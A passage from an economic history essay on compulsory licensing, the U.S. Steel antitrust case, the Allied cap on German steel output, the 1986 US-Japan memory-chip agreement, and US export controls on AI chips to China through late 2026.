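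Xerox's patents helped established companies in the copier business itself, whereas Bell's free patents had done little for telephone equipment. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) attributes the difference to what had kept competitors out of each business. Bell still controlled its customers after its patents became free, but any office could buy a Canon copier once Canon was allowed to sell one.

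Japanese companies also made a better choice of product. IBM and Kodak tried to compete with Xerox in large, fast machines for big offices. Canon, Ricoh and others made small, cheap desktop copiers for a market that Xerox had barely served. Patents from Japanese companies increasingly used words such as "compact" and "portable", while those from their American competitors used them less. The order gave American companies the same access to Xerox's patents, so it can't be the only reason Japanese companies did better.

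### What happened to Xerox

Xerox lost most of the growth in small copiers, but it remained a large and profitable company. Its revenue rose from about $2 billion in 1971, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1975), to about $8 billion in 1980. Prices roughly doubled over those years, so real revenue did too. ITIF's claim that the case destroyed a world-leading company is therefore a considerable exaggeration.

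Xerox also continued its research. Mamrak compared Xerox with a weighted average of Siemens, Bell and Westinghouse that had matched its patenting before 1972. The comparison suggests that the order led Xerox to file 16 to 30 fewer patents a year. Even a drop of 30 is less than a fifth of the estimated gain by other companies. Xerox's inventions probably fell by less than its patents did, because it had less reason to patent inventions that it would have to license cheaply.

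Patents can't show whether the order discouraged other companies from taking risks like the one Xerox took in the 1950s. Mamrak thinks this unlikely, because American authorities had imposed compulsory licensing in more than 100 cases since the 1940s and one more would hardly have changed expectations. That is reasonable for a single order, but the whole series may still have discouraged research.

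American offices got lower prices and a wider choice of machines, whoever made them. ITIF objects that cheaper copiers were not worth the loss of American leadership and jobs. That depends on how many of those jobs would have survived without the order, which nobody has estimated. At least some of the loss would probably have happened anyway, since Japanese companies had already done well in cameras and calculators without any such order.

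### Where the technology went

RCA and Xerox kept inventing things that other companies turned into large businesses. RCA demonstrated a liquid crystal display in 1968 but did little with it, and Sharp put one in a pocket calculator in 1973. Antitrust had little to do with RCA's failure to sell displays. Xerox invented the laser printer and began selling a large, expensive model in 1977. Hewlett-Packard released the first popular desktop version in 1984, with a printing mechanism made by Canon. The 1975 order may have helped Canon, because a laser printer works much like a copier.

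IBM lost personal computer business mostly to American companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Compaq. Television and copier manufacturing moved abroad because Japan already had capable manufacturers, some of which had been working on the same products for years. The orders limited what RCA, IBM and Xerox could charge, refuse or rent, but did not limit what anyone could build. To slow the technology, the government would have had to restrain their competitors too, including those in Japan.

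## Steel: the suit against U.S. Steel and the Allied limits on German output

The antitrust orders against RCA, IBM and Xerox didn't restrict their competitors, but after the Second World War the Allies restricted every steelmaker in Germany. In 1946 they limited German output to 5.8 million tons a year, about a quarter of the prewar level. They raised the limit several times, and German steelmakers didn't reach it until about 1950. The Allies dropped it in 1952. In the United States, the government's suit to break up U.S. Steel had failed in 1920, but the company lost half its market share anyway. The largest American steelmakers later took more than a decade to adopt a better furnace. Their size may have been part of the reason, but the slow growth of the American industry probably mattered more.

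### The suit against U.S. Steel

In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan merged most of the big American steel companies into the United States Steel Corporation. About 180 companies had already combined into nine by the late 1890s, and Morgan merged those nine. According to Warren's *Big Steel*, a history of the company, it initially produced two-thirds of American raw steel and 30 percent of the world's.

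From 1907 U.S. Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, invited competitors to dinners at which they agreed to hold prices steady. The dinners stopped early in 1911, and that October the Justice Department asked a federal court to dissolve the company. The court refused in 1915, and the government appealed.

In *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court voted four to three to uphold the lower court's refusal to break up the company. Justices Louis Brandeis and James McReynolds took no part. Brandeis had attacked the company before he joined the Court, and McReynolds had been Attorney General while the suit was under way. The company might well have lost if both had voted.

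The majority accepted that the founders had wanted a monopoly but held that they never got one. In the company's first ten years, its share of domestic business in finished products, where it was weaker than in raw steel, fell from 50.1 to 40.9 percent. Its business grew by 40.6 percent over the same period, which implies that its competitors' business roughly doubled. The company had needed its competitors' help to fix prices, and had stopped asking for that help before the government sued. No competitor complained of mistreatment, and about 200 customers testified for the company. The majority concluded that "the law does not make mere size an offence".

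The majority also thought a breakup would do more harm than good, because it would disrupt ten years of investment and endanger exports. The government suggested releasing only a few subsidiaries that already had their own ore and transport, but the majority found it odd to enforce the law by using companies accused of breaking it.

Justice Day, dissenting, agreed that a company may grow to any size by lawful means, but argued that U.S. Steel had grown by buying up its competition. It usually held $75 million in cash, more than the total share capital of any competitor, so it could dominate the industry again whenever it chose. The Court had ordered Standard Oil and American Tobacco broken up in 1911, even though they too had existed for years. Day thought that sparing U.S. Steel on public policy grounds would in practice nullify the law.

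The competitors' growth is good evidence that U.S. Steel couldn't keep others out. The fact that they didn't complain is much weaker evidence, because competitors benefit when a dominant company keeps its prices high. The government made this argument, pointing out that competitors followed U.S. Steel's prices because they made money by doing so. The majority replied that companies couldn't be both victims and beneficiaries, which is true, but the likely victims were people who bought things made of steel.

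### How U.S. Steel lost half its share anyway

*Losing to Win* (McCraw and Reinhardt, 1989) examines why U.S. Steel had only one-third of the American market by the 1930s.

A simple answer from economic theory is that losing share can be profitable. Suppose customers buy 100 tons of steel, each ton costs $20 to make, and the dominant company can keep competitors from expanding only by charging $22 a ton. If it ends up with the entire market at that price, it earns 100 × $2 = $200. If it charges $30 instead, competitors expand until it has a third of the market, but it still earns 33 × $10 = $330. It earns even more before its share falls that far.

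McCraw and Reinhardt found the decline consistent with this theory but had too little data to test it properly. They argued that U.S. Steel did not simply maximise its profits, because Gary wanted stable prices for their own sake and feared antitrust suits, and because the company wasn't very well organised.

There is decent evidence of the fear. In 1911 Gary told federal investigators that the heads of his own subsidiaries had criticised him for building up their competitors by keeping prices steady. He added that the company had started with too large a share of tubes, wire and tin plate, and that his policy was to let that share shrink. But he said this less than three weeks before the government sued, to officials he badly wanted to impress. Better evidence comes from 1941, when *Fortune* magazine explained why U.S. Steel had let a competitor, Bethlehem Steel, use its Minnesota iron ore.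 The article described U.S. Steel as "too big to become any bigger, for political and operating reasons".

But prosecution was probably not the main cause. McCraw and Reinhardt cite a study of 34 dominant companies whose average market share fell from 69 percent in 1905 to 45 percent in 1929, so U.S. Steel's decline was fairly ordinary. Those companies all faced the same antitrust law, however, so comparing U.S. Steel with them is a poor way to measure the effect of fear of prosecution. British Steel is a better comparison because it faced no threat of a breakup. It was formed from fourteen companies in 1967, under government ownership, and its share of the British market fell from about 70 percent to 48 percent by 1980.

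Gary's behaviour after the 1920 ruling also suggests that he was not acting only out of fear. That November he announced that U.S. Steel would not raise its prices even though its costs had risen, and said that businessmen should help keep prices stable "even at some sacrifice". The threat of prosecution probably encouraged him to do what he already wanted.

### The merger that a court did block

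The government had more success when it acted before a merger. In December 1956 Bethlehem, the second-largest American steelmaker, agreed to take over Youngstown Sheet and Tube, the sixth-largest. Together they would have had about a fifth of the country's steelmaking capacity. The government sued under section 7 of the Clayton Act, according to an early ruling by the judge in the case (Weinfeld 1958). That section forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so the government did not have to show that anyone had abused a monopoly.

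Bethlehem argued that it needed Youngstown's plants near Chicago to compete with U.S. Steel there. Judge Weinfeld of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York blocked the merger in November 1958, in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*. Four years later Bethlehem began building its own steelworks at Burns Harbor, Indiana, on Lake Michigan. The ruling therefore seems to have given the Chicago area another large plant, although Bethlehem might eventually have built one anyway.

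### Two better ways to make steel

Steelmakers burn off most of the carbon in molten iron from a blast furnace. In the 1950s American companies mostly did this in open hearths, which are wide, shallow furnaces with flames passing over the metal. The basic oxygen furnace is a deep pot, and "basic" refers to the chemistry of its lining. Workers lower a water-cooled pipe into the top and blow pure oxygen at the iron, and the carbon burns off without extra fuel. According to Time's *Austria*, a batch took barely half an hour, compared with eight hours in an open hearth. The magazine put the saving at about $3 a ton and the cost of building an oxygen furnace at half that of an open hearth.

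The Swiss scientist Robert Durrer experimented with the basic oxygen process in the late 1940s, and the Austrian company Voest brought it into production, as EBSCO's *Voest Develops the Basic Oxygen Process for Steelmaking* recounts. Other companies followed over the next 13 years.

| Company | First oxygen furnace |
|---|---|
| Voest (Austria) | 1952 |
| Dofasco (Canada) | 1954 |
| McLouth (United States) | 1954 |
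| Yawata (Japan) | 1957 |
| Jones and Laughlin (United States) | 1957 |
| U.S. Steel | December 1963 |
| Bethlehem (United States) | 1964 |
| Republic (United States) | 1965 |

The other big improvement was continuous casting. In the older method, workers poured liquid steel into moulds, let it harden into large blocks called ingots, reheated the ingots and squeezed them into slabs between heavy rollers. In a continuous caster, liquid steel flows into the top of a cooled, open-ended mould and comes out of the bottom as one long strip, which a machine cuts into slabs. Skipping the ingot stage saves fuel and metal. Austrian and Japanese companies had small casters by the mid-1950s, and Roanoke Electric Steel, a small company in Virginia, started one in 1962.

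### Did big companies slow the technology down?

Adams and Dirlam (1966), in *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation*, used the oxygen furnace to argue against the idea, associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that large companies with market power are the best innovators. No large company had sponsored the invention. The first American company to install it, McLouth, had less than 1 percent of the country's steelmaking capacity. Engineers at the large companies must have known about the process, because trade journals had covered it at length. Adams and Dirlam suggested that a large company, unlike a small one, may disturb the whole industry's comfortable arrangements if it cuts its costs.

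In the late 1970s Walter Adams told a Senate hearing that the 40 million tons of open-hearth capacity American steelmakers installed during the 1950s was obsolete from the start, a judgment he took from *Business Week*. By the time of the hearing, Japan made more than 80 percent of its steel in oxygen furnaces and cast more than 30 percent continuously, compared with 60 percent and 9 percent in the United States. Adams exaggerated slightly when he said the industry's leaders were 14 years behind Austria in adopting the oxygen furnace. By his own dates, U.S. Steel was 11 years behind and Republic 13.

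McAdams (1967), in *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation, Reconsidered*, objected that technical and economic complications made the decision harder than Adams and Dirlam allowed. David Tarr, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, later developed this kind of objection in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations* (1980), which separates choosing a furnace for a new plant from scrapping one that still works. Tarr agreed that nobody should have built a new open hearth after 1956. But a company with an open hearth has already paid for it, so it should switch only if the saving in running costs is worth the price of a new furnace.

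One study that Tarr cites put that saving at no more than $1.10 a ton in 1968 dollars, and the price of an oxygen furnace at $18 per ton of annual capacity. At those figures, the furnace would take more than 16 years to pay for itself, even without interest. When scrap metal was cheap, the oxygen furnace cost over $7 a ton more to run than an open hearth, because it can't use as much scrap. But if the saving was $3 a ton, as *Time* reported, the furnace would pay for itself in six years, and replacing a good open hearth could make sense.

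Tarr then measured how well each country had chosen its new equipment. He divided each country's growth in oxygen steelmaking by its growth in total steelmaking, and did the same for continuous casting. The United States ranked first among 28 countries for oxygen furnaces in both periods he studied, and third among 27 for casting.

| Growth of the new method as a percentage of total growth | Japan | United States |
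|---|---|---|
| Oxygen furnaces, 1956–1964 | 61 | 132 |
| Oxygen furnaces, 1964–1974 | 100 | 356 |
| Continuous casting, 1969–1974 | 76 | 109 |

Percentages above 100 are possible because companies also replaced old equipment. As a result, the measure greatly overstates how well a slowly growing industry adopted oxygen furnaces. Suppose a country's capacity grows from 100 million tons to 110 million because it builds 13 million tons of oxygen furnaces and 5 million tons of new open hearths, and closes 8 million tons of old ones. It scores 130 percent, although it built open hearths that it shouldn't have. A country that grows from 10 million tons to 100 million and uses oxygen furnaces for 80 million of the extra tons scores only 89 percent, although most of its steel industry is modern. Tarr acknowledged that replacement raises a country's score, and warned that a high score did not mean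 the country had modern plants.

His broader point about growth still seems right. Japanese steel output grew about tenfold between 1956 and 1974, while American output grew by about a quarter. Japanese steelmakers therefore had far more chances to choose new furnaces, and would have ended up with a larger share of modern ones even if managers in both countries had made equally good decisions.

This excuses only those of the 40 million tons of open hearths that companies ordered before about 1956, while the oxygen process was still unproven at large scale. Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, compared individual plants, since one company might own both a plant that suited the new furnace and one that didn't. Oster found that adoption depended on both how profitable the furnace would be at each plant and the size of the company. The circumstances of the plants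 therefore can't explain the whole difference between companies.

Size doesn't always make a company slow. Yawata was Japan's largest steelmaker and had an oxygen furnace six years before U.S. Steel did. The Soviet Union, where the state owned every steelworks, adopted oxygen furnaces more slowly than the American companies. Tarr reports that a Soviet steel official complained in 1961 that the seven-year plan still assigned 79 percent of new capacity to open hearths, and apparently nothing changed until the argument reached Khrushchev. The large American companies were probably a few years late in choosing oxygen furnaces for new capacity. A lack of competition may have contributed to the delay, but it can explain only part of Japan's lead.

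### Small mills do what the court would not

The competition that the government had wanted in 1911 eventually came from minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. They need no blast furnace, iron ore or coal, so they can be profitable at a much smaller size than integrated plants, which make their own iron. The average minimill shipped $153 million of steel a year, compared with $647 million for the average integrated plant. Minimills began with low-priced products such as concrete reinforcing bars. They made 24 percent of American hot-rolled bar in 1977 and 81 percent in 2002, but they still had only about 15 percent of the sheet steel market in 1997.

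Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) measured the effect in *Reallocation and Technology*, using census records of individual American plants from 1963 to 2002. Total factor productivity is the amount an industry produces from given quantities of labour, materials and equipment. In steel it rose by 28 percent between 1972 and 2002, compared with 3 percent in the typical manufacturing industry. The number of steelworkers fell by 80 percent over the same 30 years.

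About a third of the gain in productivity came from minimills taking business from integrated plants. Minimills also became more productive, and the two effects together explain almost half of the gain. The integrated plants caught up with minimills by 2002 because the worst ones closed and the better ones took over their customers, not because the typical plant improved. Most of the plants that closed made products that minimills also made. Bell's equipment suppliers had become more productive in much the same way after deregulation.

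Customers gained too, as real steel prices fell by half between 1982 and 2000. In the 2013 version of their paper, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimated the benefit to buyers at $9 billion to $11 billion a year. Imports also put pressure on American steelmakers in those decades, but the researchers allowed for this and still attributed most of the change to minimills. That is plausible because integrated plants closed in the lines of business that minimills had entered.

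The Supreme Court may still have been wrong not to break up U.S. Steel in 1920. Minimills did not become serious competitors until about half a century later, and Americans may have paid too much for steel in the meantime. But a breakup would have produced several companies with the same blast furnaces and open hearths, and it is hard to say whether they would have competed as hard as the minimills did.

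### The Allied cap on German steel

After the Second World War, the four powers occupying Germany decided to shrink its heavy industry, starting with steel, so that it could not rearm. The Soviet Union proposed a limit of 3 million tons a year and Britain proposed 12 million. After four months, the four powers settled on 5.8 million, as Time reported in 1946. They would let Germany keep enough plants to make 7.5 million tons. *Disarmament in Germany*, a February 1946 newspaper report on Papers Past, describes the plan to remove or destroy the rest.

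The Allied governments deliberately restricted Germany's whole steel industry while they had armies in the country, yet they kept raising the limit on output. The output figures below are for western Germany.

| Date | Limit, in millions of tons a year | Output that year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | 5.8, for all of Germany | 2.6 |
| August 1947 | 10.7, for the British and American zones | 3.1 |
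| 1949 | 11.1, for West Germany | 9.2 |
| 1951 | 11.1, plus steel for Western defence | 13.5 |

For the first few years the limit had little direct effect, because German steelmakers couldn't have reached it. They were short of coal, food and railway wagons, and until the currency reform of 1948 they were selling steel for nearly worthless money. According to Time's *Economics*, when Britain and the United States announced the higher limit in 1947, experts thought the Germans would need until 1951, with good luck, to produce that much. The limit started to matter around 1950, but by then the Allies were about to make exceptions to it.

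Dismantling plants did more lasting damage than limiting their output. Fandom's *Morgenthau Plan*, a user-edited wiki page, says that by 1950 the Allies had cut western Germany's steel capacity by 6.7 million tons. Even if that figure is right, West Germany could make about 14 million tons a year in 1951, nearly twice the capacity the 1946 plan would have left in all of Germany. By 1960 it was making 34 million tons a year. The cap may have delayed some investment in the late 1940s, but it had no obvious effect on the size of the industry ten years later.

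### Japan's largest steelmaker, divided and reunited

In Japan, the American occupation authorities tried to reduce the power of individual companies. They had the Japanese parliament pass a law against excessive concentrations of economic power in 1947. They considered breaking up 325 companies but split only about a dozen. One was Japan Iron and Steel, which the Japanese government had formed in 1934 by merging its Yawata works with several private companies. In April 1950 it became two main companies, Yawata Steel and Fuji Steel.

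The split did not slow the industry. Japan made about 5 million tons of steel in 1950 and 93 million in 1970. Yawata and Fuji had to compete with each other and with ambitious companies such as Kawasaki Steel, which built a large new works on Tokyo Bay in the early 1950s. That competition probably encouraged them to modernise. But Japan also had fast-growing demand, good coastal sites and a government eager to help, so the split can't explain much of the growth.

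Yawata and Fuji merged again in March 1970 to form Nippon Steel. Japan's competition regulator had objected at first but agreed after the companies gave up some of their plants and know-how to competitors. The division had lasted 20 years, 18 of them after the occupation ended. Like U.S. Steel and British Steel, the reunited company then lost market share. McCraw and Reinhardt report that Yawata and Fuji together made 36 percent of Japan's raw steel in 1967 and that Nippon Steel made 28 percent in 1984.

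### Why the victors gave up

The Allies could have enforced the German limit indefinitely, but they were also paying for it. Germany had to import food, and British and American taxpayers covered whatever its exports couldn't pay for. The 1946 plan relied on Germany selling textiles, ceramics and other harmless goods instead of steel and machinery. By August 1947 the British and American authorities had calculated that exports of these goods would have to rise by about 90 percent to meet Germany's higher export needs without help from other industries. They described this as "obviously impracticable" in their revised plan, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces. Other countries in western Europe also needed German coal and machinery to rebuild.

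The four powers had also stopped cooperating. In July 1947 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain had accepted the 1946 limits on condition that the occupiers treat Germany as a single economy (Hansard's *Level of Industry Plan*). Because they had not, Britain considered itself free to change the limits. It was willing to do so, since it had originally wanted a limit of 12 million tons.

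France opposed the increase in permitted German output because it had suffered three German invasions in 70 years and wanted German coal for its own steelworks. German History in Documents and Images' *The Western Allies on the Desired Level of Industry in Their Zones* (1947) records that French officials refused to withdraw their objections. Britain and the United States published the new plan the next day anyway.

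The Korean War, which began in June 1950, removed much of the remaining support for the cap. Western governments were rearming and short of steel, and West Germany was now a likely ally against the Soviet Union. They formally kept the limit of 11.1 million tons but allowed West Germany to exceed it for defence orders. The war doesn't explain the earlier increases in the cap. The largest came in 1947, when the main concern was the cost of the occupation.

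In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in the summer of 1952, when the Allied limits on German steel ended. France finally accepted the end of the cap because the Community served it better, giving it access to German coal on equal terms and a share in supervising the Ruhr, Germany's main steel region. West Germany accepted the Community's supervision willingly because the same rules applied to French steelmakers, and no foreign army had to enforce them.

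## Limits on foreign chip industries: Japan in 1986 and China since 2022

The United States has twice tried to restrain a foreign chip industry with trade rules alone, without the military occupation that was in place when the Allies capped Germany's steel output. In 1986 it pressed Japan to accept minimum prices for memory chips, and since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The agreement with Japan made memory more expensive, raised Japanese profits and helped South Korean companies enter the business. The controls on China have probably left it with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had. But they have also moved customers from Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, to Chinese chipmakers, so the long-run effect is much less certain.

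### Japan takes over memory chips

The dispute with Japan was mainly about DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold a computer's data while it is working. DRAMs from different companies are interchangeable, so buyers mostly choose on price. Between 1978 and 1986 the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 percent and the Japanese share rose to about 75 percent, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996). In 1985 demand for computers weakened and the memory market shrank by 60 percent. Every American company that sold DRAMs to other firms left the market except Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho.

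Micron accused its Japanese competitors of dumping, in this case selling chips in the United States for less than cost plus a normal profit. Other American companies made the same complaint about EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. The Commerce Department preliminarily found that one Japanese company would have had to almost triple its EPROM prices to make them fair.

In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), Irwin doubts that Japanese sales caused the American losses. Three-quarters of the fall in American companies' revenue in 1985 came from weak demand, and Japanese companies were losing money too. Imports from Japan fell from 29 percent of American consumption of one common DRAM in 1983 to under 14 percent in 1985. Irwin wasn't a neutral observer. He worked in 1986 and 1987 for the President's Council of Economic Advisers, where economists were sceptical of the industry's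 case. But the import figures came from the government's own investigation.

A rule against selling below cost also works badly for memory chips, because they get cheaper to make with practice. Suppose a company's first million chips cost $10 each, the second million $6 and the third $4. If it charges $7 throughout, it makes a profit of $1 million on sales of $21 million. But it sells each of the first million chips for $3 less than it cost to make, which looks like dumping.

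### The agreement and the tariffs

The United States and Japan reached an agreement on July 30, 1986. Every quarter, the Commerce Department would use each Japanese company's costs to set a minimum price for its sales in the United States. Japan would also monitor the prices its companies charged in other countries. The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024) reproduces the text, which includes a clause against government programmes that "stimulate inordinate increases" in chipmaking capacity. Foreign companies then held about 8.5 percent of the Japanese market, and a secret letter stated that the American industry expected their share to rise to slightly above 20 percent within five years.

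Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to make companies charge more. It issued production targets and could delay export licences for companies that ignored them. Compliance was poor at first, especially on sales to other countries, and the foreign share of the Japanese market hardly moved. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping outside the United States and $165 million to the lack of progress in Japan.

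The tariffs led Japanese companies to start following MITI's instructions. By November the administration was satisfied that the dumping had stopped and lifted the portion of the tariffs it had imposed for dumping.

### Who gained from dearer memory

DRAM prices normally fall quickly after a new chip comes out, but the price of a standard chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. A boom in computer sales caused some of the increase. The production cuts raised prices further, partly because they had discouraged companies from building new capacity.

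EPROMs also had minimum prices, but their prices did not spike as DRAM prices did. American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, and Japanese companies had a much smaller share of that market. The price floors were therefore most harmful where few companies outside Japan could increase production. DRAM prices also stayed well above the official minimum after MITI eased its controls in 1989, and Irwin suspects that Japanese companies had learned from the restrictions to hold back output together.

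Japanese companies made about $1.2 billion in profit on a single generation of DRAM in 1988, money they could spend on research. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese companies received about 90 percent of the memory producers' guaranteed profits. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory for less than their American competitors.

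One rough estimate that Irwin cites is that American chipmakers gained $260 million, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion, for a net American loss of about $940 million. Another rough calculation is that computer makers cut one job for every job the agreement saved in memory chips.

The agreement didn't cover South Korea. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai entered the DRAM market faster because prices were high, and in 1998 South Korean companies overtook Japanese ones, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. The agreement, which some people blame for Japan's later decline in chips, gave South Korean companies a better start. But Samsung had been making DRAMs since 1983, the price floors ended seven years before Japan lost its lead, and Japanese companies had several very profitable years in which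 to prepare.

American companies did not return to DRAMs. Seven of them planned a joint venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 when too few buyers would commit to it. The American industry recovered by making microprocessors and other specialised chips, and Irwin concludes that the agreement had little to do with the recovery. That seems right about the price floors, but the market-share target did better. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, which Irwin partly credits to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers.

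Opposition from American computer makers ended the price floors. They had not organised against the agreement in 1986, but after prices rose in 1988, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a group to oppose it. The two governments dropped the floors in 1991 but kept the target.

### The supply chain for AI chips

Samsung could enter the memory business because other companies would sell it the machines. An advanced AI chip is much harder to make, and at several stages only a few companies can do the work.

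| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Advanced factories | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
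| AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (United States), Huawei (China) |

Engineers use design software to arrange billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work. A factory then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects the pattern with light, and other machines etch it or deposit new material. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw the finest patterns in one exposure. The factory then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that this memory is scarce everywhere.

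A factory without extreme ultraviolet machines can draw fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with an older machine, but each extra exposure is another chance to ruin the chip. If a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure succeeds 98 percent of the time, 82 percent of chips work with one exposure per layer (0.98¹⁰), but only 55 percent work with three (0.98³⁰). Each working chip then costs about 50 percent more, before counting the additional machine time.

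The United States doesn't have a monopoly on most of these stages, but almost every advanced factory uses some American software or machines. The United States claims authority under its export law over certain foreign products made with them. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make some chips for Chinese customers, even though it is a Taiwanese company with most of its factories in Taiwan. American law is harder to apply to Dutch and Japanese machines, so Washington also needed those governments to cooperate. The Dutch had refused since 2019 to let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 both countries restricted more equipment.

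### What the United States restricted in 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The limits applied to factories making advanced memory and to those making processors with modern transistors at what the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Officials would normally refuse licences to Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips.

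The announcement emphasised weapons, military planning and surveillance, but the same chips also run commercial AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), officials linked the new controls to the national security adviser's broader goal to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The controls were therefore a deliberate attempt to slow down one country rather than the technology itself, which American companies remained free to develop as fast as they could.

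### Three years of changes

The 2022 chip limit applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that nearly matched the best American ones of late 2024.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test. It also extended the controls to more countries and blacklisted several Chinese chip designers. Factories anywhere that use American technology to make chips for these blacklisted companies need a licence to deliver them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The department also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, a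 rule still in force in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

Nvidia responded with the H20, which was much slower at calculation but had fast memory. This made it poor for training models, which mostly requires calculation, but quite good for running them, which often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The American rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles.

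| Chip | Approximate score | Memory speed, in terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, along with more software and equipment. The memory limits were arguably as important as those on finished chips, because Huawei depended on foreign memory for its own AI chips.

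Policy became much less consistent in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April and let them resume three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

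In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. The U.S. government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

### How matters stand in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026, and replaced near-automatic refusal of export licenses with individual review for the H200, similar chips and weaker ones. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and exports could not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, stayed off limits.

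In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Part of the reason was now that the Chinese government required import licences. ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries only in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American officials had apparently approved up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

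On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its most powerful approved chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says this raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

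The United States also tightened controls on remote access to its chips that week. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries over the internet, which has much the same effect as importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says a new rule will stop companies from getting around the controls this way. From November 19, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

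The November rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Some restricted chips have entered China illegally, and on December 3 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about this.

### What the controls have done so far

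China's factories have fallen further behind. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, was producing some chips at 7 nanometres by mid-2022, about four years after TSMC. In late 2025 analysts took apart a phone containing SMIC's most advanced chip and found that the process used to make it was still behind the 5-nanometre process TSMC had introduced in 2020. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometres. The October 2022 controls don't fully explain this gap, because the most serious obstacle was the lack of extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch had blocked three years earlier.

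Chinese AI chips are closer to American ones in quality than in quantity. Huawei's 910C scores about three-quarters as high as the H200, partly because it combines two processors in one package. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. As an official who runs the controls, Kessler had some reason to choose a low figure, and some private estimates were several times higher. At his figure, Huawei's output for the year would have a combined score of at most 2.4 billion, compared with almost 3.2 billion for the H200s that the United States approved for ByteDance and Tencent alone.

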